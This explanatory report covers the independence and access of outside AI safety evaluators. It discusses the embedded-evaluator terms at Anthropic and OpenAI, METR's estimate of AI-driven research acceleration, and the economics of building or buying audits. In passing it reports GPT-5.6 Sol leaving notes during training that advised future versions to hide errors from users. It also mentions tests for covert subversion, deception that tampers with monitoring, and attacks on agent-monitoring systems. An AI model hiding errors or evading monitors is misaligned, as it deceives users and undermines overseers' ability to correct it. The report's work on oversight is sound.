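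The signatories ask that developers neither own nor govern the organisations that evaluate them, and that the two have no other significant business together. They also reject any payment that depends on the findings. Evaluators should keep full editorial control and disclose their conflicts of interest. Developers should use several evaluators with different views and allow them to say where they disagree. The signatories also want evaluators protected from retaliation, including through funding that would continue after an unflattering report.

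Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture appears to break the condition on other business. Direct payment alone would not break any of the conditions if the amount did not depend on the findings. But an evaluator paid this way would still hope for the next contract, so the demand for lasting funding is probably more useful than the ban on payment by result.

The letter's proposals would also benefit some of its signatories. Several run specialist evaluation organisations that would gain work if every developer embedded outsiders, and a rule against other business with the developer would exclude large consultancies that might compete with them. The rule is still sensible, and many of the signatories are academics with no such organisation to promote.

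Others doubt that the evaluators meet their own standard. Bak-Coleman replied to the letter with his analysis of their funding, and his second post examines AEF-1, the minimum conditions that the signatories offer as a model. The AEF-1 checklist includes a question about whether evaluation staff work for the developer or a direct competitor at the same time. Somebody who left the developer last month, or who has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. Bak-Coleman contrasts this with the journal *PNAS*, which asks authors about competing interests over the previous 48 months.

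Bak-Coleman gives the example of Tom Cunningham, who left OpenAI for METR and then worked on METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI. The report's AEF-1 checklist does not mention Cunningham's previous job. METR's assessment of Anthropic likewise recorded no simultaneous employment, despite the talks about a job. But Bak-Coleman learned of those talks from METR's own disclosures, so readers could find the conflict even though the checklist had no question about it. A careful evaluator would also take AEF-1's general requirement to disclose potential conflicts to cover both cases, but more specific questions would help with less careful evaluators.

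An auditor's ties to a competitor of the company under audit present another difficulty. Goodfire, which is now assessing models at OpenAI, received an investment from Anthropic in April 2025. If Anthropic still has the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not prevent Goodfire from doing the work. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that he cannot tell from the public announcements whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. He points to an alternative in the rules of two American heart associations, which let experts with ties to a competing manufacturer discuss a treatment guideline but not vote on the affected recommendations.

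Strict independence rules can exclude some of the few people able to do the work. METR shares a research centre with some AI company staff and has disclosed that some people on one of its projects had close personal relationships with such staff. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have crossed paths in their careers. Brundage and colleagues suggest a compromise in which recent employees of a developer do narrow technical tasks on an audit but do not lead it. Lead auditors should also hold no shares in the company.

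Rules on revenue are also hard to apply when there are few clients. In other fields, a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees counts as a threat to the firm's independence. If all clients paid the same amount, an evaluator would need at least seven to keep each below 15%, and at least eleven to keep each below 10%. There may not be that many leading developers willing to pay for an audit. Brundage and colleagues therefore think that the limit for AI may have to be higher, or that evaluators should take on other work. A large firm can do that more easily than a non-profit with fewer than 50 staff.

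### What the proposals and laws require

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence to place in an audit. Higher levels have stricter rules on independence.

| Level | Length and access | What the audit could still miss | Rough cost | Rules on independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months, with black-box access and some internal information | Well-hidden abilities, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 | Standard disclosure of conflicts |
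| AAL-2 | Months, with partial access to internals, company records and staff | Faults in areas that the auditors did not sample, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Waiting periods between jobs, income from several sources, published terms |
| AAL-3 | Several years, with white-box access and the right to examine anything | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year | Somebody other than the developer pays |
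| AAL-4 | Continuous, with unannounced inspections and checks on hardware | Completely new ways of evading the checks | Several million dollars a year | Several separately chosen teams, probably with government involvement |

The costs are rough guesses. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for leading models in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They did not expect the higher levels to be feasible before 2027. SecureBio had four working days with GPT-6 Astra, which would fall short even of AAL-1, since an audit at that level typically takes a few weeks.

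An in-house team cannot meet any of the four levels, because all require a third party. It can still make an audit cheaper by keeping good records and writing a clear safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. At AAL-2, auditors use these documents to direct their work but base their conclusions mainly on evidence they gather themselves. Anthropic's direct payment of Accenture would rule out AAL-3, whatever access Faculty received.

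Somebody also has to check the auditors. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after the Enron scandal, does this for the auditors of listed companies. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar body for AI, with government-approved standards and the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Like the repeated measurements in Gujarat, this would make it more likely that somebody notices a lenient report.

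Two Californian bills from 2025 proposed parts of such a system. An early version of SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models, and developers of certified models would have had a defence in some lawsuits over injuries. Certification would have been voluntary, and an in-house team could not have issued it. Developers would have had a reason to choose the most lenient certifier, so the scheme would have depended heavily on how closely the attorney general supervised the certifiers. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, to which the public could report misconduct, but it would not have required developers to hire an auditor.

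California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, requires large developers to report how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new model's most serious risks. A developer whose own staff did all the work can comply by saying so, and the public at least learns that no outsiders were involved.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them. NPR reports that the Act recommends outside evaluators but does not require them, so developers can use their own staff. Koivula and Tlaie note that the accompanying Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, specifies when a developer needs an independent assessment. Signatories generally must use qualified outsiders as well as their own testers, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or the developer has searched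 for a suitable evaluator and found none. The second exception could matter a great deal because so few evaluators are available.

The EU's AI Office can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to evaluate it. It can demand access through the developer's interface or other means, including the source code. The developer cannot choose the examiner or lawfully refuse the examination, so the office has a form of independence that no private evaluator has. The developer's own team cannot replace the office's evaluation, but it would probably have to prepare the access and answer the examiners' questions.

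The White House Accord of September 2026 is voluntary. In it, the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA promised to monitor what their systems can do and whether they follow human intentions. In-house teams can do this monitoring. The leaders also promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", so the companies cannot rely on in-house teams alone, but each company picks its own evaluator. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the evaluators' letter, told NPR that only a legal duty to allow outside evaluations, with rules on how extensive they must be, would change the balance of power.

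OpenAI regards its agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as meeting its commitments under the Accord. thezvi finds that claim plausible and approves of the choice of evaluators, but argues that the agreements fall short of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's earlier promise to give outsiders the same access as employees.

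## Evaluators who work inside the developer

Employee-like access, which Altman promised in September, would let outside evaluators study a developer's unreleased models and training records and talk to the staff who made the decisions. Evaluators can hire researchers, rent GPUs and write software on their own, but they have to work inside the company to get this access. In exchange, they use the company's machines, follow its security rules, sign confidentiality agreements and usually give the developer some say over what they publish.

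A deployer such as the bank will never see this evidence, only the published report, so it needs to know what the evaluators could examine and what the developer could remove.

### Anthropic's three tiers

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR staff had office space, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic had recently become more open in these talks.

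Anthropic plans three tiers of evaluator. Those in the lowest tier investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is in this tier, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, though Anthropic may redact parts of what they write. The top tier adds employee-like access, which only METR has so far.

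Anthropic's employees may share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, the risk that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) lists three exceptions: customer data, information covered by lawyer-client privilege, and details of the models' architecture. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic withholds the architectural details because the evaluators may also work for other companies, but says it will generally try to share them, after internal approval, when a question really requires it. This exception would hamper an interpretability team, which normally needs to know how a model's layers fit together, but it probably matters less to a team that studies incidents and safety practices.

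METR can publish its views on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic cannot veto them, and can require redactions only in narrow categories defined in advance. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted material.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside the largest banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argued in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that the comparison is unfavorable to Anthropic. Large banks get whole teams of examiners, who rotate and follow procedures developed over decades. Six people with an employee's access also receive an employee's volume of documents, and Krell expects them to spend most of their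 time keeping up. His firm sells security services, but his point about numbers is hard to dispute. Bank examiners also have legal authority, whereas Anthropic set up its arrangement voluntarily.

### How fast AI speeds up Anthropic's research

In a separate project, METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. This is the most detailed published example of what inside access can produce. The question matters because dangerous abilities could appear suddenly if AI systems greatly accelerate AI development.

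METR had tried to assess this from outside Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) reviewed what the company's February risk report said about automated research and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Part of Anthropic's evidence was a staff survey, which METR criticised for its sample size, coarse questions and framing. An outside review can show that an argument is weak, but measuring the acceleration requires internal data.

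This time, METR received a great deal of data. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's summary of it, which lists internal surveys, benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training efficiency and computing power, staff numbers, the amount of code written and spending on AI agents. METR also interviewed about 15 key staff. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.

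The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch AI index described earlier. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models had risen before and after October 2025:

acceleration = points gained per year since October 2025 ÷ points gained per year before

METR's result was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic had made about two years of progress, by the old pace, in one year. Anthropic's own report on its Haiku 5.5 model had put the figure at 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure is higher because it included newer models that the public cannot use.

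METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it. If the rate has doubled and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would still be progressing at 1.2 times the old rate without AI. If the rate has risen only 1.3 times, the same share would mean that AI has added about 24% to the old rate.

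Most of the help comes from AI models that assist researchers. Anthropic's staff told METR that the models do not yet make major contributions on their own to the most important parts of training, but described signs that this could happen soon. METR found no shortage of ideas, data or computing power that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. It is not confident in this finding because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it got more detailed information.

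Some of Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures. In informal Slack polls, they estimated on average that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considers these polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same amount. If AI made researchers 12 times as fast at half of their work but no faster at the other half, such as waiting for experiments to finish, they would complete all of it only 1.8 times as fast.

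The main estimate has weaknesses too. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate improvement in work that is harder to check. Anthropic's early growth may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent rate look better. If a more typical early rate were 20% higher, the estimate would fall from 1.9 to about 1.6. But METR says the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects.

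The access changed some minds. METR's researchers had thought a marked acceleration would be surprising, because research usually brings diminishing returns and progress had relied on growth in computing power. By the end, most of those on the project thought the pace had probably doubled, though they still disagreed. An outsider who saw only the released models could have argued that progress had jumped once, with the Mythos model, and otherwise continued at the old rate. thezvi considered that a valid reading until METR added the internal models.

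The conclusion also has consequences under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safety measures to what its models can do. METR's Ajeya Cotra, who was not on the project, compared the assessment with the policy. In her reading, Anthropic had already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. For the public version, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative and replaced the detailed list of the data METR had seen with a summary. thezvi notes that Anthropic also removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so readers cannot judge one of the most worrying conclusions.

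Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. According to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German version of METR's text, METR could still publish its overall conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had redacted information, and say whether the findings depended significantly on the redacted information. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and says that the table and other notes cover every redaction that mattered to its conclusions.

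The terms Anthropic announced in October for the embedded team are better than those for the assessment in two respects. Anthropic may redact only information in categories agreed beforehand, and METR may say whether it considers the redactions justified. In the assessment, METR could tell readers that evidence was missing, but the terms METR published did not mention a right to say whether removing it was justified.

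The newer terms might not have saved the evidence. In October, Anthropic cited details of training and computing power as examples of commercially sensitive information. If the agreed categories include these details, an embedded team studying the same question could lose much the same material. The narrower terms should help more with incidents and safety practices, because the important facts there, such as whether somebody ignored a warning, reveal little about how to build a model.

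Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would help competitors go faster, increasing the risk that worries METR. The argument is reasonable, but it also suits Anthropic's business, and outside readers cannot tell how many of the redactions it applies to.

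Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when METR published its findings. A finding that Anthropic's research had doubled in speed might attract investors but also alarm regulators, so it is hard to say whether it would help or hurt the company. Anthropic did at least let METR publish a conclusion that many people found alarming.

On the same day, METR published a second report, which reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's August risk report. METR had seen both the public and private versions. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Someone who reads both versions can give the public a useful warning even without permission to publish the private one. The redactions also limited how precisely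 METR could state its own estimates.

### OpenAI's pilot

OpenAI's programme, announced on 16 November, gives four organisations separate and narrower tasks. The table combines the terms that OpenAI and the assessors have described.

| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Size not reported | Size not reported | Interpretability researchers, number not reported |
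| Length | Four months | Not reported | Six weeks, with about eight more intended for early 2027 | Not reported |
| Question | Could models covertly work against OpenAI, and would OpenAI notice? | How did models misbehave in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and what did its checks miss? | How good and how complete are OpenAI's alignment tests? | What happens inside models during training? |
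| Access | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems, approved staff | Checkpoints, recorded attempts at tasks and monitoring records from that run | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety documents, researchers | Model internals, analysed with Goodfire's own platform |
| Payment | Fee not reported; OpenAI supplies tools and computing power | No fee, under METR's policy for risk assessments | Fee not reported; OpenAI supplies tools and computing power | Fee not reported |
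| Publication | Two reports, after redactions | Findings, after redactions | Findings, but not those about internal-only models | Some findings; the main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

Reinforcement learning is training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. The fee policy is on METR's *Featured Research* page.

Apollo's task is the most precisely defined. It will check four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developer, that demanding tests do not bring out subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind subversion. OpenAI has some reason to want these checks. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* cites OpenAI's own finding that GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, began leaving notes that advised future versions to hide errors from users.

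Apollo can query intermediate versions of models and see the reasoning and rewards recorded in training runs, but only for the claims, models and periods that it and OpenAI have agreed on. OpenAI may withhold data for technical reasons, for security or to protect its intellectual property, but it has promised not to withhold or redact anything merely because it looks bad. Apollo may explain how any redactions affect its conclusions.

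Under a further rule, Apollo may publish what it learns in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was off for a week, for example, Apollo needs OpenAI's confirmation or other evidence, such as the system's records. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a claim, Apollo can tell readers so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The rule keeps office rumours out of the report, but it makes misconduct hard to report when the only evidence is what people say.

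METR will examine one training run and set its own priorities within it. According to thezvi, OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed a broader survey of misalignment. METR and OpenAI have also provisionally agreed on an assessment of OpenAI's monitoring systems, but have not settled its scope.

If Transluce reported that OpenAI's tests cover deception poorly, the bank would have reason to rely less on those tests and more on its own. But if the weakness appears only in a model that OpenAI uses internally, Transluce cannot tell the public.

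thezvi regards Goodfire's role as contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. If that is right, the company at least gave up a large sum to stay separate.

### The argument over Altman's promise

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* that the assessors have very narrow scopes, that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

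Apollo's restriction on conversations relies on a list of approved OpenAI staff. OpenAI chooses the names, though Apollo can suggest some. If anyone else at OpenAI approaches the Apollo team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An unlisted employee with a serious complaint therefore couldn't discuss it with the evaluators without the company knowing. Von Arx pointed out that employees help evaluators find their blind spots, and an unlisted employee may know about a problem that nobody thought to include in the agreement.

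Internal messages would help for a similar reason. They may show who disagreed with the decision recorded in an official document, and why. They also contain a lot of unrelated and private material, so OpenAI has some reason not to open all of them, but it could have allowed searches on agreed subjects.

Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired were harsher. One of them, Tomek Korbak, who had been the company's technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident, called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to walk back quietly. Another, Mikita Balesni, recalled outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access during his last week, and said nobody could explain why this was necessary after Altman's promise.

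The published terms support the dismissed employees' main complaint, because employees do not normally need permission to talk to most of their colleagues. However, people who have just lost their jobs may judge their former employer severely. According to thezvi, OpenAI said it dismissed them for improperly sharing information during an outside collaboration on safety. Fair or not, the dismissals may discourage the remaining staff from talking freely to evaluators.

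thezvi adds that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he considers the main purpose of embedded evaluators. California's attorney general may get further with this question than they do. ITPro reports that the state sued OpenAI in the week of the announcement, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. A court can order a company to produce internal records, while the evaluators have to negotiate for them.

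OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list and can get statements from OpenAI about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors were getting deep access to the tools and models that matter most for checking important safety claims.

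A narrow scope has advantages to which the critics give little weight. Six people with four months and four claims can examine each claim thoroughly and state clearly which ones they could not check. If they could examine the whole company, they would have to choose what to look at, and readers might assume that they had looked at everything. But a narrow scope works well only if the questions are right, and the developer has a large part in choosing them. For example, METR's assessment at OpenAI cannot find misbehaviour that occurred in a smaller training run.

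OpenAI's pilot thus does increase access but does not fulfil Altman's pledge. Anthropic has so far given only one organisation employee-like access, and evaluators in its lowest tier need permission to publish. By that measure, Apollo's terms at OpenAI are better than SecureBio's at Anthropic and worse than METR's.

### What the evaluators can take home

An organisation that places evaluators inside a developer gains less lasting capacity than their access might suggest. The data stay on the developer's machines, and confidentiality agreements limit what the evaluators can tell others. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects have no access to the work of METR's team embedded there. This separation protects Anthropic's secrets, but METR, which has fewer than 50 staff, learns little from the six on that team until they publish.

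Evaluators can reuse their skills and methods at another company. In March, METR reported that one of its employees had spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring AI agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. In October, it described a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, in which one METR employee and one from Redwood Research also found new vulnerabilities. An evaluator that has done this once presumably knows better which records to request and which weaknesses to look for. It can use that knowledge without carrying secrets from one company to the other.

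An evaluator's own research also improves its judgement once it is working inside a developer. METR had studied how people use AI at work for years, and had found that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to productivity surveys. In its survey of 349 technical workers, the median respondent reported that AI had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2, and METR doubted even that. This gave it good reason to question an average of 12 from a Slack poll. A team without its own research would have found it harder to challenge Anthropic's numbers.

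The evaluator also depends on the developer's staff to explain what it sees. METR worked most closely with two Anthropic employees, who collected data, analyzed it and commented on the results. METR believes they know more than anyone else at Anthropic about measuring how much AI speeds up the company's development work. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR also describes its flow of information as relatively narrow. Anthropic denied a small number of its requests for data. Two helpful experts can save an evaluator weeks of work, but they also influence which data it sees first and how it interprets that data.

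An evaluator could keep more of its work if it negotiated this beforehand. It could write its analysis software outside the company and bring it in, so that it still has a copy when the project ends. It could also ask to take home its code and notes on method once the developer has checked them for secrets. Neither measure would let the evaluator keep the evidence, so it would have to ask for access again if the developer later disputed a finding.

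### Whether anyone can repeat the findings

Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat METR's assessment the way technicians repeated the pollution measurements in Gujarat, because the models and internal records are not public. METR says that readers have to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal, and that the report does not achieve what it calls evidence transparency.

Publishing the redacted evidence would not settle the matter, because much of it had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to combine it. A second team with the same access might therefore reach a different estimate even if neither team made a mistake. This makes a second opinion more valuable, because it would show how much the result depends on METR's judgement.

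Outsiders can check the first finding, the pace of improvement, by running benchmarks on the models that Anthropic has released and calculating how fast the scores are rising. If Anthropic releases the internal models too, outsiders can test whether these fit METR's curve. This would take time, and it would not show that AI had caused 80% of the acceleration, because that estimate depends on internal evidence.

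A developer could let a second evaluator examine the same data under the same confidentiality rules and publish whether it agrees with the first. The public would still have to trust people who had seen the evidence, but would no longer depend on one organisation. A government institute would be a good choice, since it has experience with secret material and does not compete with METR for donations. In the United States, Congress could also demand the full report, as the journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested.

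Anthropic has promised to publish its own analysis of how fast it is progressing, including where it stands under its Responsible Scaling Policy. That analysis may reveal some of the missing evidence. But Anthropic would be checking a report about itself, using the same data and perhaps the same two experts, so its agreement with the report would add only a little confidence.

### What METR asked for and what it got

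The day before Anthropic announced its three tiers, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, let evaluators publish promptly, and disclose redactions and limits on access. METR was already assessing Anthropic's research on terms the two had agreed earlier, so that assessment is a test of what the proposals would change.

METR got its roughly 15 interviews, but their scope was fixed in advance and excluded particularly sensitive topics. The embedded team's terms look closer to the proposal, since Anthropic's employees may talk to the team's members as colleagues. Apollo's terms at OpenAI are further from it, because OpenAI picks which staff Apollo talks to and must be told if anyone else approaches Apollo.

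METR finished the main assessment on 29 October and published it only a week later, even though Anthropic had to go through 100 pages. The review of the August risk report came out the same day, more than two months after the company issued the report. In that time Anthropic had finished training at least one more internal model. When readers learned that the public report had understated the acceleration, the report already described an earlier stage of the company's research.

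METR got about half of the openness it wanted. It could tell readers that Anthropic had refused some requests and removed most of the best evidence, but it could not describe in detail the data it had seen. Readers know roughly how much is missing, which is better than having a report that only seems complete. They still cannot weigh the missing evidence themselves, and rules about disclosing redactions would not change that unless developers also redacted less.

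By 23 November, METR had listed no report newer than the two of 5 November. An account of OpenAI's pilot that thezvi published after that date describes no change in the pilot's terms, though he hopes it will lead to the access Altman promised. The embedded METR team's first report on Anthropic will be the first test of the narrower redaction categories. Apollo's two reports on OpenAI should show how often the company declines to confirm what its employees have said.

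## Choosing between building, buying and sharing

Only a developer can give outsiders access to its unreleased models and internal records. Organisations have more choice about how they get staff, software and computing power. Economists call this choice "make or buy" and have studied it since the 1930s. They have found that building tends to be the better choice when an organisation needs something often, when the thing is specific to that organisation, and when nobody can predict its exact needs well enough to write them into a contract.

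### Why companies make some things themselves

In *The Nature of the Firm*, Coase (1937) argued that companies exist because using the market has a cost, even though people could in principle buy every service there. Buyers have to find out prices and negotiate a contract for each exchange. One long contract saves negotiation, but the longer it runs, the less the buyer can predict what it will want the supplier to do. An employment contract gets around this by setting only the limits of the job and letting the employer decide the details later. Coase thought this mattered more for services than for goods, because buyers can describe most goods in advance.

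Companies buy some of what they need because managing more activities raises costs and causes more mistakes, especially when the activities are very different. Coase argued that a company grows until doing one more thing itself would cost as much as buying it. A bank that set up an interpretability laboratory would have to manage work very different from lending.

Williamson (1979) argued in *Transaction-Cost Economics* that buying is normally cheaper if contracts are easy to write and enforce, because a supplier with many customers works on a larger scale and those customers are unlikely to all need it at once. Building becomes more attractive when the work requires investments that would be worth much less to anyone else. Several suppliers may bid for the first contract, but the winner then learns things its competitors don't know. By the time the contract comes up for renewal, the buyer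 and the supplier would find it hard to replace each other, so each can hold out for better terms whenever circumstances change. A company with its own team can give it new instructions without renegotiating a contract, but it recovers the cost of setting the team up only if it needs the work often.

Written instructions cannot always replace this experience. Williamson cites a Hungarian factory that imported a machine for blowing lamp bulbs. An identical machine worked well in Germany, but the Hungarian factory went a year without producing a flawless bulb.

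In his Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics*, Williamson (2009) counted more than 800 empirical tests of the theory by 2006 and reported that they broadly supported it. All of them predate audits of large language models. He also acknowledged an old complaint that economists can explain almost any arrangement afterwards by pointing to some transaction cost. An organisation should therefore check the three conditions before it decides.

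The theory also compares two ways of getting the same product, but an audit's value depends partly on who carries it out. A developer might therefore need an outside auditor even if in-house audits were cheaper in every respect.

### The three conditions in audit work

How often an organisation needs an audit depends on what it is checking. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, distinguish three levels of audit. Findings about a model's behaviour go out of date fastest, because people find new ways past its safeguards and developers release major models roughly every 110 days. Findings about the surrounding systems, such as monitoring and access controls, last longer. Findings about governance, such as who can stop a release, last longest. This is a reason to build the capacity for frequent model testing and to buy the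 occasional governance review.

But frequency can also favour buying. Klein (2006), in *The Treatment of Frequency in Transaction Cost Economics*, notes that economists use the word in at least three senses, including how often the same two parties trade. A contractor that hopes for more work from the bank has a reason to test the bank's assistant carefully. When a developer hires an auditor to examine the developer's own model, however, the hope of more work gives the auditor a reason to be lenient.

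Much of what an audit requires, such as Inspect or a rented GPU, works equally well for any organisation. But the bank's scenarios, labelled conversations and staff knowledge of loan terms are specific to the bank. A contractor that tests the bank's assistant for two years will also learn where it tends to go wrong, and a new contractor would have to learn this itself. The bank can depend less on the contractor by keeping ownership of the scenarios and labels. It could also switch to a standard benchmark that several firms can run, though the benchmark would not cover the bank's fees. Williamson notes that a buyer can often make a product less specific in this way, but that the product then suits the buyer less well.

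Contracts for audit work are hard to write because the most valuable findings are often unexpected. The Hugging Face investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, and OpenAI could have refused the extra time. The Frontier Model Forum says there are no technical standards for testing the most advanced models. A contract therefore can't simply refer to a standard, as a contract for wiring a building can.

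Uncertainty favours building only if the resource is also specific. If the bank doesn't know how much computing power it will need next year, it should rent. The same applies to methods that may soon be out of date. An organisation that hired a permanent team to train sparse autoencoders in 2024 would have ended up with specialists in a method that later added little in *AuditBench*. If it had used an outside firm instead, it could have let the contract end.

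### A break-even calculation for the bank

Suppose building costs a fixed amount F a year plus v for each audit, and an outside firm charges p per audit. For N audits a year, building costs F + vN and buying costs pN. Building is cheaper if

N > F ÷ (p − v)

If an in-house audit costs as much as the outside price even before the fixed costs, building never pays.

These figures are invented to illustrate the rule. The bank hires two specialists at $250,000 each, including overheads, and spends $100,000 a year on software, security and training, so F is $600,000. Each audit costs another $20,000, mostly for the time of loan staff who label conversations. An outside firm charges $120,000 per audit, which is $100,000 more, so the break-even point is 600,000 ÷ 100,000, or six audits a year. If the bank audits its assistant four times a year, after each quarterly update, buying costs $480,000 and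 building costs $680,000.

This leaves out the costs of waiting and of losing a supplier. Let d be the cost of delay per outside audit, q the chance of losing the supplier in a given year, and L the cost of replacing it. Building is then cheaper if

N > (F − qL) ÷ (p + d − v)

Suppose the outside firm needs three weeks longer to start than an in-house team would, and each week of delay to an update costs the bank $10,000. Suppose also that the bank has a 10% chance each year of losing the firm, and that replacing it and repeating old tests would cost $400,000.

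| Change to the original figures | Break-even audits a year | Cheaper at four audits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0 | Buying |
| Add the cost of delay ($30,000 an audit) | 4.6 | Buying |
| Add the risk of losing the supplier ($40,000 a year) | 5.6 | Buying |
| Add both | 4.3 | Buying |
| Add both, with delay twice as costly | 3.5 | Building |
| Outside price falls to $80,000 | 10.0 | Buying |
| Bank needs a third specialist | 8.5 | Buying |

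If the bank has a 10% chance of losing its supplier, the loss would have to cost more than $2 million to make building cheaper by itself. Delays alone would make building cheaper if they cost more than $50,000 an audit. The bank should therefore find out what a late update costs before it examines the risk of its supplier going bankrupt.

Building also causes delay. If the new team spends nine months setting up its tests before it can complete an audit, the bank has to buy three audits in the meantime, each costing $100,000 more than an in-house one would have. Spread over four years, this adds $75,000 to the yearly cost of building and raises the original break-even point from 6 to 6.75 audits a year.

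The number of audits affects the comparison most, and the bank doesn't fully control it. If the developer updated its model every month, the bank would need 12 audits a year. At the original prices, buying them would cost $1.44 million and building $840,000. But an outside firm can reuse most of its work when it tests the same assistant again. If it charged $120,000 for the first audit and $60,000 for each of the other 11, buying would cost $780,000, making it the cheaper option again. An organisation should therefore ask what repeat tests would cost before it hires anyone.

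### Internal audit at a developer

A leading developer meets all three conditions. It needs tests for every new model and for many versions it never releases, its systems are unlike anyone else's, and it cannot predict what the next model will do. Even a rapid review takes six to eight weeks, according to Gomez and colleagues, which is up to half the time between major releases. A permanent team can start while the model is still in training.

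Gomez and colleagues consider how a developer could set up an internal audit function, which checks the company's controls and reports directly to its board. It could staff the function with employees, outsource it, or co-source it, meaning that a permanent in-house team directs the work and hires outside specialists for parts of it. Gomez and colleagues rate four risks for each model:

| Model | Lack of independence | Lack of expertise | Leaks of sensitive information | Cost and inflexibility |
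|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Co-sourced | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Outsourced | Low | Medium | High | Medium |

An in-house team knows the company and can follow up its findings for years. Developers have plenty of technical experts but may have few people who know how to run an audit. A developer that moves engineers into the audit team needs a waiting period so that nobody audits a control they have just designed. An outside firm brings experienced auditors and can start quickly, but it knows less about how the company works in practice. The company also has to share sensitive information with the firm or restrict the audit.

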